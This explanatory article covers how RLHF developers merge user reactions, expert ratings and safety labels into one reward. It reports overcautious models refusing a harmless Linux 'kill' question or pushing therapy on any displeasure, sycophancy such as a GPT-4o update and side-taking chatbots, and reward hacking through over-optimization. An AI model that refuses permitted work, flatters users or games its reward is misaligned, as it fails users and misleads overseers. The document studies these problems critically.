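# Combining several user feedback signals into one reward, and the values the combination encodes

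## User feedback signals and the need for a single reward

A user feedback signal is a recorded reaction to something a computer system showed a person, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, a heart, a reply, a report, or a return visit the next day. Social media companies use these signals to rank posts. Chatbot developers use them for training, usually alongside ratings from paid experts and labels for unsafe content. Ranking and training both require an order from better to worse, but the signals often conflict. Somebody therefore has to write a rule that combines them into one score, and that rule determines which signal has priority in a conflict.

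For chatbots this happens late in development. A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, and then to follow instructions. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers call the score the reward and the model being trained the policy. In mathematics or programming, an automatic checker can often supply the reward. No such checker exists for advice about a divorce, so developers rely on people's reactions. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered its users, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that "the set of reward signals, and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior" of the finished model.

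### From reactions to a reward model

A training run can involve more than a million responses, too many for people to rate as the model produces them. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would react, and use its prediction as the reward. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each prompt and response.

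The simplest kind learns from yes-or-no reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built one at Meta from the hearts that people can leave on messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They took a million examples, labeled each response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, and trained a model to output the probability $p$ of a heart. Training of this sort minimizes the cross-entropy loss

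$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $y$ is the label. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what actually happened, and it climbs steeply when the model was confidently wrong. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the heart came and 2.30 if it didn't.

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team oversampled hearted messages until they made up a tenth of the data. An average response will therefore score near 0.1, although its real chance of a heart is closer to 0.001. The scores work for ranking responses but would be misleading if read as literal probabilities. A zero is also ambiguous, because the person may have disliked the answer, or liked it and never thought of pressing the heart. The labeling rule in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) instead counts silence as no verdict, along with sarcasm and thanks for the effort.

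Expert ratings more often come as comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden score $r$ and assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

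Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. Adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so the scores have no natural zero. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a response was good, since the annotator may have picked the less bad of two wrong answers.

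Adding a heart probability, which lies between 0 and 1, to a Bradley-Terry score, which can be any real number, gives a meaningful result only after someone decides how the two scales correspond.

### From a reward model to a trained policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to raise its score. Raising the score and nothing else tends to go badly. The reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy under enough pressure will drift toward strange text that happens to score well. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model the policy started from. The policy then maximizes

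$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows large when the policy favors responses that the starting model would almost never have written. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it began, while a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

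Best-of-n selection is a cruder method. The model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them all to select the best. Lambert uses the name only for selecting a response at inference time, which leaves the model unchanged, and uses "rejection sampling" when the developer then trains on the selected responses. Han and colleagues trained on the selected responses, with $n = 4$ and a KL penalty. Raising $n$ optimizes the reward more strongly, much as lowering $\beta$ does. Taken too far, this leads to over-optimization, where the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

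### What each kind of signal can show

A thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart is the most direct evidence that an answer pleased or annoyed someone. Negative reactions are easier to interpret than positive ones. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, whereas positive reactions can reflect things other than the quality of the answer. At Meta, hearts were concentrated in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing. People often used them to say goodbye and rarely gave them to refusals, even when refusing was right.

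Approval ratings can also miss harm that users don't notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated. They flagged those in which the assistant might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. In the rarer cases where the transcript showed that harm had occurred, approval was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words, often with regret, but above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Because these ratings cover whole conversations and come only from people who chose to rate, they can't show which response prompted the rating or how other users felt.

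Behavior is more plentiful, because users produce it unprompted. They regenerate an answer, close the tab, or type a correction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated about a hundred conversations turn by turn and found that, in the later turns, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of this feedback was negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, or asking for something missing. Users rarely praised the chatbot, and sometimes they did so because it had complied with requests it should have refused. Such messages are also hard to classify automatically. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, sorted the turns into positive, negative and no feedback with 55 percent accuracy.

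Developers were using implicit feedback well before the current generation of chatbots. The bots in *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned from a weighted combination of implicit signals, in which the user's sentiment and laughter each had a weight of 0.10. Behavior is probably most informative when the user has to do something with the result. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on how programmers respond to its edits, and currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. It expects feedback to become rarer but "crisper" as the agent takes on longer jobs, because programmers will be judging a complete outcome.

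One alternative to momentary reactions is a delayed outcome, such as whether a person still uses the product a week later. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they tracked this kind of retention. Among new users, a ten-point rise in the first-day heart ratio went with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same rise went with 5 percent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 percent lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and the team warns that retention itself is difficult to model because such a distant signal has little connection to any particular response.

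A return visit isn't proof of benefit either. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side were about 25 percent more convinced afterward that they were in the right and 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher in quality and themselves 13 percent more likely to come back. The study measured intentions, so actual return visits might show a different pattern. Still, it gives reason to doubt that return visits will correct the bias in ratings, because both the ratings and the intentions to return favored the chatbot that took the user's side.

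Experts can check facts and apply a written standard consistently, which ordinary users have neither the time nor the reason to do. But experts aren't the people who asked the question, and Han and colleagues argue for using hearts because annotators' judgments may not match what everyday users care about. Experts also see only the text, so they never learn whether the advice worked.

Safety labels are even narrower. They record whether a response breaks rules the developer chose, often on prompts written to provoke a violation. They can't record whether a harmless response was useful, and the easiest way to be harmless is to refuse. Lambert reprints an exchange in which a user asked an early chat model how to "kill" a Linux process, and the model refused because it treated the question as a request to harm a living being.

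### Why training needs one number

Since these signals fail in different places, there is a good argument for using several of them together. Training, however, can only use one number per response. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring response, but if one response leads on thumbs ratings and another leads on safety, neither is the highest until someone decides how the two signals compare. Gradient-based training also needs a single number, because each update makes a response more or less likely, and the reward determines the direction and size of that change. Lambert writes that modeling preferences "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function."

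Developers have some choice about where to combine the signals. Han and colleagues gave each of their three reward models (hearts, helpfulness and safety) its own set of prompts, so they never had to add up three scores for one response. All three models still influenced the parameters of the same policy, and the weights still determined how strongly each one did so.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they feel fine now and plan to stop taking their medication. Answer A is agreeable and congratulates the user on listening to their own body. Answer B is candid and warns that stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous, then suggests talking to the prescriber before changing anything. Three reward models score both answers on the same scale from 0 to 1.

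| | Thumbs-up | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (agreeable) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Answer B (candid) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The first calculation gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, the base weights in the Meta experiments, and leaves out thumbs. Answer A's reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47, and answer B's is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.76, which is 0.29 higher.

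Adding the thumbs-up score with a weight of $w$ brings the totals to $0.47 + 0.9w$ for A and $0.76 + 0.4w$ for B. The totals are equal when $0.5w = 0.29$, or $w = 0.58$. With $w$ at 0.3, B still leads by 0.88 to 0.74. With $w$ at 0.7, A leads by 1.10 to 1.04, so the policy gets a higher reward for cheering the user on.

At the crossing point, thumbs-up carries about 37 percent of the total weight, less than helpfulness does, so a developer could reasonably believe from these weights that helpfulness still came first. The change is also abrupt under best-of-n. If A and B are the leading candidates, B wins every time at a weight of 0.57, and A wins every time at 0.59. The crossing point of 0.58 is specific to this pair of answers. Other prompts have their own crossing points, and the developer normally picks a single $w$ for all of them without knowing where most of those points lie.

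Combining user approval and safety scores into a single reward requires a weight, which raises the question of who chooses it and on what grounds. The weight's meaning isn't obvious either. It could reflect a judgment about how much safety to give up for a user's approval, or it could just be a setting that gave good results in testing, and it would change if someone rescaled the scores. It is also unclear how the weight affects training over a million responses, since the policy can produce answers that nobody had in mind when they chose it.

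## One reward model per signal, or one model for a joint target

A developer can combine feedback signals after reward models have scored an answer, or before training a reward model. In the first case, per-signal models, like the three in the medication example, each predict one signal, and an aggregation rule such as a weighted sum turns the predictions into a reward. In the second case, the developer trains a single joint model on a target that already merges the signals, such as an annotator's overall rating or a number that a script computes from a thumbs rating and a safety label.

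Per-signal models are easy to confuse with copy ensembles because researchers call both "ensembles." A copy ensemble is several reward models that predict the same target and differ only in their random starting point or their training examples. If three copies score an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, at least one is wrong, and averaging the scores or taking the lowest is a way to cope with that error. If a thumbs-up model scores an answer 0.9 and a safety model scores it 0.2, both may be right, since users may love an answer that is unsafe. Adding copies of either model wouldn't settle which signal should take priority.

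### Separate networks, heads and gates

The plainest per-signal design trains a separate network for each signal. Each network can have its own data and its own loss, but scoring an answer means running all of them. It is cheaper to train one network with several heads. The network reads the prompt and the answer once and converts them into a list of numbers, the features. Each head is a small layer that computes one predicted signal from those features. Training usually minimizes the squared error

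$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \left(h_k(x,y) - s_k\right)^2\right]$$

where $h_k$ is the prediction of head $k$ and $s_k$ is the recorded value of that signal.

The developer still has to combine several scores, and fixed weights suit some prompts better than others. Safety matters much more for a question about explosives than for algebra homework. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made the weights depend on the prompt. Their reward model, ArmoRM, had 19 heads for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, trained on ratings from eight datasets. They then froze the heads and trained a gate, a small network that takes the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights adding up to 1. Most heads favored long answers, so the team subtracted some of the verbosity score from each head's score, choosing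 the amount that brought the head's correlation with verbosity to zero.

ArmoRM did well for its time, scoring 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied its underlying network scored 83.6, and a reward model more than forty times as large scored 89.3. But ArmoRM is only partly a per-signal design. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on preferences between whole answers, so the weights it gives the signals come from a joint target. The gate takes only the prompt as input, so two answers to the same prompt are still compared by weighted sums with the same weights.

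### Ways to merge signals before training

One way to build a joint model is to pool comparisons that annotators made by different standards, some judging helpfulness and others safety, and train a single Bradley-Terry model on all of them. Annotators can also combine the standards themselves by giving each answer an overall rating, or a script can compute the preference label from separate ratings. For example, the public dataset UltraFeedback includes separate ratings for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers often average the four and mark the answer with the higher average as preferred. Wang and colleagues point out that this discards information, since a pair of answers scored 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair scored 2 and 3.

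Language models can also do the merging. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a judge model grades answers against a checklist written for each prompt. In the explicit version, the judge grades each item separately and a formula adds up the weighted grades. In the implicit version, the judge receives the whole checklist, with a rough indication of each item's importance, and returns one overall score. The developer doesn't have to tune numerical weights in the implicit version, but nobody can tell from the score how much each item counted.

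### Anthropic's single model and Llama 2's pair

Two chatbot projects from the early 2020s faced the same conflict between helpfulness and safety and chose opposite designs. Anthropic trained one reward model on pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked with a chatbot and chose between two answers at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful answer. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer, which the team counted as the worse one.

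A reward model trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other, tending to score higher the answers that the other group of workers had judged worse. The team then varied the mixture in steps of 10 percentage points, keeping the total at about 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on a mixture could do well on both tasks, and the exact proportions mattered less for larger models. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may first classify the conversation as one kind or the other and then score it accordingly.

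Earlier in the project, many policies trained on the reward recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. A flat refusal was probably enough to score very well on hostile prompts, whereas a helpful answer took more skill. The workers had also picked the *more* harmful answer on those prompts, so the data gave little guidance on excellent replies to harmful requests, such as explaining the problem and trying to talk the person out of it. The team partly fixed the imbalance by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the policy trained on both kinds of data as significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness data alone.

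Meta trained two reward models for its open-weight chatbots, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on the chatbots, argues that a single reward model would have a harder task because it would have to pick the better answer and also distinguish hostile prompts from harmless ones. Each model's training data still included some comparisons of the other kind. Helpfulness comparisons made up 10 percent of the safety model's data and made that model more accurate on pairs where both answers were safe.

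On Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2 percent of the time and the safety model 56.2 percent. On the safety comparisons, the safety model was only slightly ahead, at 64.5 percent to 62.8 percent. These figures show some specialization, but they compare the two models only with each other and with outside reward models. Without figures for a single model trained on all of Meta's data, we can't tell whether two models were better than one.

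A rule decided which of the two scores became the reward:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if the prompt has a risk tag, or } R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The team then rescaled the result to keep training stable. At the threshold of 0.15, 89 percent of the answers the safety filter flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55 percent of all unsafe answers.

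This rule has no weights, yet it makes strong tradeoffs. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9. Its reward before rescaling is 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. Extra safety above the threshold doesn't raise the reward on these prompts. On tagged prompts, the rule ignores usefulness, so a refusal gets the same reward as a careful answer with the same safety score. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a newsletter post, criticized the rule on similar grounds, saying that it needed work for answers with high helpfulness and low safety, or the reverse. With the risk tag, the rule explicitly identifies the kind of conversation before choosing how to score it, which Bai and colleagues suspected their single model of doing internally.

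### A hidden value inferred from behavior

Merging the signals was harder at Twitter, because users reacted to posts in more than a dozen ways and nobody had rated the posts overall. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) treats whether a user values a post as a hidden variable $V$, which is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Clicks, replies and viewing times are evidence about $V$, and the target is the probability that $V$ is 1 given everything the user did.

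Since nobody observes $V$, the method needs an anchor, meaning a reaction whose relation to value the designer is willing to assume. The team studied notifications about tweets and chose the "See less often" button as their anchor, assuming that nobody who presses it values the notification. They also assumed, before looking at any behavior, that a notification has a 50 percent chance of being valuable.

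A simplified version shows how the anchor gives meaning to the other behaviors. Suppose that pressing the button depends only on whether the user values the notification. Let $a$ be the share of all users who press it, and $a_b$ the share among users who showed some behavior $b$, such as replying. Everyone who presses the button is in the half who don't value the notification, so people in that half press it at a rate of $a/0.5$. Users who showed behavior $b$ press it at that rate multiplied by the probability that they don't value the notification, which gives

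$$P(V=0 \mid b) = \frac{0.5\,a_b}{a}$$

If 2 percent of all users press the button but only 0.2 percent of those who reply do, the probability that a replier values the notification is 95 percent. Nobody had to choose a weight for replies to get this estimate.

The simple version can also produce impossible probabilities. If 5 percent of the people who tap on a notification go on to press the button, the formula gives 1.25. When Milli and colleagues assumed that all behaviors were independent once value was known, they got a negative probability of value for nearly every behavior and reset those to zero. But people were more likely to press "See less often" after opening a notification, presumably because they had to read it before they could judge it. Once the model included that link, the results became plausible. Tapping on a notification in the app implied a 65 percent chance that the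 user valued it, watching a video 77 percent and replying 93 percent.

The method also captures combinations that a weighted sum can't. It estimated a 0.91 probability of value when a long period of activity followed opening a notification from the phone's home screen, but only 0.64 when the same activity followed a tap inside the app, probably because the user was already in the app for other reasons.

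The designer still makes important choices, including which anchor to use, which links between behaviors to assume, and how much of the historical data to treat as valuable. Milli and colleagues considered using favorites as the anchor but noted that people also favorite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. The anchor they chose defines value largely as the absence of annoyance, so a notification that tempts people without irritating them would probably score well. They checked that the results formed a sensible order and recommended further tests, such as comparing the inferred value with users' survey responses.

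### When both designs give the same reward

For the most common aggregation rule, the weighted sum, the choice of design makes no difference in principle. Suppose the developer merges two signals into the target $T = w_1 S_1 + w_2 S_2$ and trains a joint model on it with squared loss. If the same answer would get different reactions on different occasions, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the joint model therefore learns the expected value of $T$ for each prompt and answer. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the signals are correlated:

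$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid x,y] = w_1\,\mathbb{E}[S_1 \mid x,y] + w_2\,\mathbb{E}[S_2 \mid x,y]$$

Separate models that each learn the mean of one signal give the same reward as a single model that learns the mean of the signals' weighted sum, provided the developer adds up the separate predictions with the same weights. Suppose an answer earns a thumbs-up 90 percent of the time and passes a safety check 40 percent of the time. With weights of 1 and 2, its reward is 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.7 under either design.

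Adding up separately fitted heads gives exactly the same formula as fitting one head to the sum of the signals, even on a small dataset, if the heads are linear layers on frozen features and the developer fits them by least squares to examples that include every signal. Differences arise when the developer treats the signals differently. Cross-entropy loss on a yes-or-no signal also trains a model to predict the mean, so the sum can include a thumbs or heart model, but only if that model's training data keep the real proportions of yeses and noes. Meta's heart model would need correcting first because its training data oversampled hearted messages a hundredfold.

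The equality also requires a numerical target. Suppose answer A gets 5 stars from 40 percent of raters and 2 stars from the rest, while answer B gets 3 stars from everyone. A has the higher average, 3.2 to 3, but B wins 60 percent of the time when one rating of A is compared with one of B. A squared-loss model trained on the stars therefore favors A, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same raters' comparisons favors B.

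A related trap arises when the developer trains one model but adds up a separate loss for each signal. Lukasik, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels*, compared this with adding up the labels themselves. Their goal was a single ranking, which they judged for each label by how often an item with the label ranked above an item without it. With a suitable loss, adding up the labels leads to a ranking by the plain sum of the labels' probabilities. Adding up the losses leads to a ranking by a weighted sum, in which label $k$ has the weight

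$$\alpha_k = \frac{a_k}{\pi_k(1-\pi_k)}$$

where $a_k$ is the coefficient that the developer wrote down and $\pi_k$ is the share of items that have the label. With equal coefficients, a heart that appears on one message in a thousand gets a weight of about 1,001, and a thumbs-up that appears on one in ten gets about 11. Each percentage point of heart probability then counts 90 times as much. In practice the imbalance is smaller when reactions are hard to predict, because a rare reaction's probability also varies less, and doubling the chance of a heart has roughly the same effect as doubling the chance of a thumbs-up. But when the item fully determines both labels, the rarer one wins every conflict. Lukasik and colleagues call this "label dictatorship," and their experiments favored adding up the labels.

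### When the reward depends on signals coinciding

The two designs can rank answers differently once the aggregation rule is nonlinear. A developer might switch from a weighted sum to the minimum of two signals so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes this problem in checklist grading, where a weighted sum lets an answer that misses a critical item recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones.

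Suppose response P always earns exactly one of two approvals, each equally likely. Response Q always scores 0.4 on both signals. Response R earns both approvals half the time and neither the other half.

| Response | Predicted signals | Minimum of the predictions | Average of the actual minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

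Per-signal models predict each average and then take the minimum, so they favor P over Q. A joint model trained on the actual minimum favors Q, because P never earns both approvals at once and its minimum is always 0. The minimum of the averages can never be lower than the average of the minimums:

$$\min\left(\mathbb{E}[S_1], \mathbb{E}[S_2]\right) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\min(S_1, S_2)\right]$$

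The gap is widest when only one signal occurs at a time, as with P. Per-signal models also give P and R the same score, because separate averages don't show whether the two signals occur together.

The right design depends on what the developer wants the minimum to ensure. If the signals are "useful" and "safe" and every conversation should be both, the joint model correctly rejects P. The per-signal calculation is correct if the developer only wants to keep each signal's average from being low.

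Predicting more than an average helps only in part. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained heads that predict the full distribution of each rating and used it to penalize answers that risk a very low score. Such heads would separate an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that half of people love and half hate. But P and R have the same distribution on each signal separately, so these heads couldn't tell them apart. A developer who needs to distinguish them would have to train another head to predict whether an answer earned both approvals, which amounts to adding a small joint model.

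The same caution applies to Twitter's hidden value, because the inferred value depends on which behaviors occur together. Predicting each behavior separately and then computing the value from those predictions would generally give a different ranking from training a model on the inferred value.

### The weights inside a joint model

A joint model appears to avoid the question of weights, because the final formula contains none. They are in the training data instead. Suppose that, for the same pair of answers, annotators judging helpfulness choose A 90 percent of the time and annotators judging safety choose A 20 percent of the time. If a fraction $q$ of the pooled comparisons comes from the helpfulness annotators, the share of comparisons that favor A is

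$$0.9q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.7q$$

A Bradley-Terry model trained on the pool scores A higher once $q$ exceeds 43 percent. Hiring more annotators for one task therefore has the same effect as raising that task's weight.

In Anthropic's experiments, Bai and colleagues changed the data mixture and also varied how heavily they weighted the loss on harmlessness data. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion. The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons came from different kinds of conversation, so a capable model could probably learn both standards and when to apply each. Proportions should matter more when the standards conflict on the same prompts, as in the medication example, and a larger model can't remove that conflict.

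Instructions to annotators also set priorities. Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit, so the workers' own sense of the terms decided borderline cases. Choosing which comparisons to keep can matter just as much, and it affects per-signal models too. Meta excluded from its safety data any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer answer. In effect, this gives safety absolute priority on those pairs, but that priority doesn't appear in any coefficient. Averaging the four UltraFeedback ratings also sets priorities, even if a developer does it only for convenience, because it gives honesty and instruction following equal weight.

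### Rare signals, patchy data and changing priorities

With real feedback, the practical differences between the designs matter more than the mathematical ones. Signals arrive at very different rates. A separate reward model for hearts can have its own sampling scheme and use as much data as the developer can find. A computed joint label needs every signal for the same answer, or a guess at the missing ones. ArmoRM could train its 19 heads on eight datasets because no example needed all 19 ratings.

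Patchy coverage can still cause problems with separate models. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that in Anthropic's original data, the standard annotators applied always matched the type of prompt. A safety model trained only on the hostile prompts would have no relevant training data for scoring a recipe or a cover letter, and the worse-than-chance results suggest that its scores would be poor. A weighted sum would still add those scores to the reward. One remedy is to include some helpfulness data in the safety model's training, as Meta did with a 10 percent share. Another is Meta's rule of using the safety score on untagged prompts only when that score is very low.

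The compute needed to run several reward models depends on how much they share. Separate networks must each process every answer, which becomes substantial over a million responses. Heads on a shared network need little more compute than a single score. ArmoRM's team saved the frozen network's features, then fitted the heads on a CPU and trained the gate on one GPU.

Per-signal models are more convenient when priorities change, because the developer can edit the formula and reuse the same reward models. A joint model has to be retrained on new labels, or on new ratings if it was trained on overall human ratings. New weights take effect at once in a feed, or in best-of-n selection when a user asks a question, but a policy already trained on the old reward doesn't change until it is trained again. MORLHF, one of the methods tested in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), trains a separate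 policy for every weighting. For one pair of reward models for summaries, the policies trained with different weights ended up close together, so changing the weights offered little real choice. In dialogue, the study's reward models disagreed more often than not about which of two answers was better, and improving one objective usually made the other worse.

Separate scores are also easier to inspect. Wang and colleagues imagine a reward that is based 40 percent on helpfulness and 60 percent on length. A developer with separate scores can notice this and lower the weight on length, but a developer with a single score can't see it. Even so, a head may not measure what its name suggests. Most of ArmoRM's heads tracked verbosity until the team corrected them. Researchers can also look inside a trained reward model, though this takes considerably more work than comparing two scores. *Understanding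 Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) identifies relevant neurons and switches them off. The method found such neurons in every model tested except GPT-2 Large, where switching off the neurons it identified had minimal effect.

### Head-to-head tests

Few studies have compared the designs directly. Three from 2025 and 2026 did, all using ratings that annotators or language models gave on request. None used thumbs, hearts or return visits.

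Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained two kinds of output together on one shared network. A Bradley-Terry head learned from choices between two answers, and a set of attribute heads learned from ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Training minimized the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss and the attribute heads' squared error. The choices and ratings didn't have to cover the same prompts or answers.

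Joint training improved both the Bradley-Terry head and the attribute heads. With a 2-billion-parameter network and 40,000 choices, the Bradley-Terry head scored 71.0 on RewardBench, compared with 64.2 for the same kind of model trained alone. With 400,000 choices and a different set of attribute ratings, the gain was smaller, from 68.2 to 72.8. The attribute heads had more room to improve because attribute ratings are scarce. On a 7-billion-parameter network, the average of the attribute scores rose from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on a second benchmark, RM-Bench.

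The study also tested training the two models separately and combining their scores. The team used each reward model to train a policy and, in a second test, to select the best of up to 405 answers. Both tests used prompts unlike those in the reward model's data, and a larger reward model graded the results as a proxy for human judgment. In policy training, the separately trained pair improved steadily and beat two earlier methods for preventing reward hacking. In best-of-n selection, it did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone because the weak attribute model made the combined score worse. The jointly trained network beat all of these in both tests.

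Using the Bradley-Terry head alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute heads, so the benefit came mostly from what the shared network learned during training. The developer could ignore the attribute scores afterward. This supports collecting separate signals, but it doesn't show that a developer has to combine their scores to get the reward.

It also gives little information about signals that conflict. Zhang and colleagues prove that a high Bradley-Terry score guarantees a minimum average attribute score, but the proof assumes that the two are positively correlated. That assumption is reasonable for correctness and coherence, but much less so for thumbs-up and safety on a prompt like the medication question, where the more popular answer is the more dangerous one. Even when the assumption holds, the proof guarantees only a minimum, so the answer with the higher Bradley-Terry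 score can have the lower attribute average.

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared one overall score with ten heads, one for each safety rule, such as preventing discrimination. A large language model rated the answers in about 70,000 pairs on every rule, and the heads learned to predict those ratings. The single-score models learned from human choices between the answers. The team's own method gives less weight to rules whose ratings are spread evenly across the scale, because those rules predicted people's preferences less accurately in their data. The figures are percentages of correctly ranked pairs on RewardBench's safety tasks, for two underlying language models.

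| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, default start | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| Single score, starting from an existing reward model | 82.7 | 79.3 |
| Ten heads, random weights | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Ten heads, learned gate | 86.0 | not reported |
| Ten heads, weights from *ENCORE* | 88.5 | 83.1 |

Ten equally weighted heads beat the better single-score model by 2.8 points in the first column and lost to it by 1.6 in the second. Random weights also beat equal ones in the second column, so equal weighting isn't a safe default. The starting point of the single-score model mattered more than the number of heads. Its default version on Llama 3.1 ranked only 13.6 percent of pairs correctly for harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 70.4 percent for the equally weighted heads. On Llama 3, the better single-score model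 got 78 percent of those pairs right and the equally weighted heads got 42 percent, so either design can favor refusals too much. The comparison also changes both the design and the training data, because the heads learned from detailed ratings and the single-score model learned only from choices.

*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap, for models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness and proposed weights for the two ratings on each question. The answer with the higher weighted total counted as better. Among pairs whose totals differed by at least 2 points, a model trained to predict only the total ranked 79.1 percent correctly. A version that first trained separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness, froze them, and then trained a small network to combine their scores reached 85.5 percent. Training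 the heads and the total together reached 96.3 percent.

Zhang and colleagues likewise found that training separate heads jointly worked better than combining them later. But the single-score model learned only from the total, while the other two also learned from the ratings behind it. Wen and colleagues also measured how well each design reproduced labels derived from GPT-4o's ratings and weights, so the 96.3 percent figure indicates that the model learned GPT-4o's tradeoffs, but not necessarily that it agrees with users.

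## What a weight does during training

A signal's influence on the trained model depends on its coefficient in the reward formula (its nominal weight), how much its scores vary, how they relate to the other signals' scores, and what the training algorithm does with the total. Weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety therefore don't by themselves give helpfulness 70 percent of the influence.

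### Nominal and effective weights

Training compares answers, so a signal has an effect only if it separates them. If every answer has a safety score of 0.8, safety adds the same amount to every reward and can't change which answer wins, however large its weight. A signal's effective weight is the share of the variation in the combined reward that the signal accounts for. If the combined reward is $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$, the effective weight of signal $i$ is

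$$e_i = \frac{w_i \,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The covariance is positive when answers that score well on signal $i$ also tend to have a high combined reward. The effective weights add up to 1 because the variance of $R$ is its covariance with itself, which splits into one term per signal:

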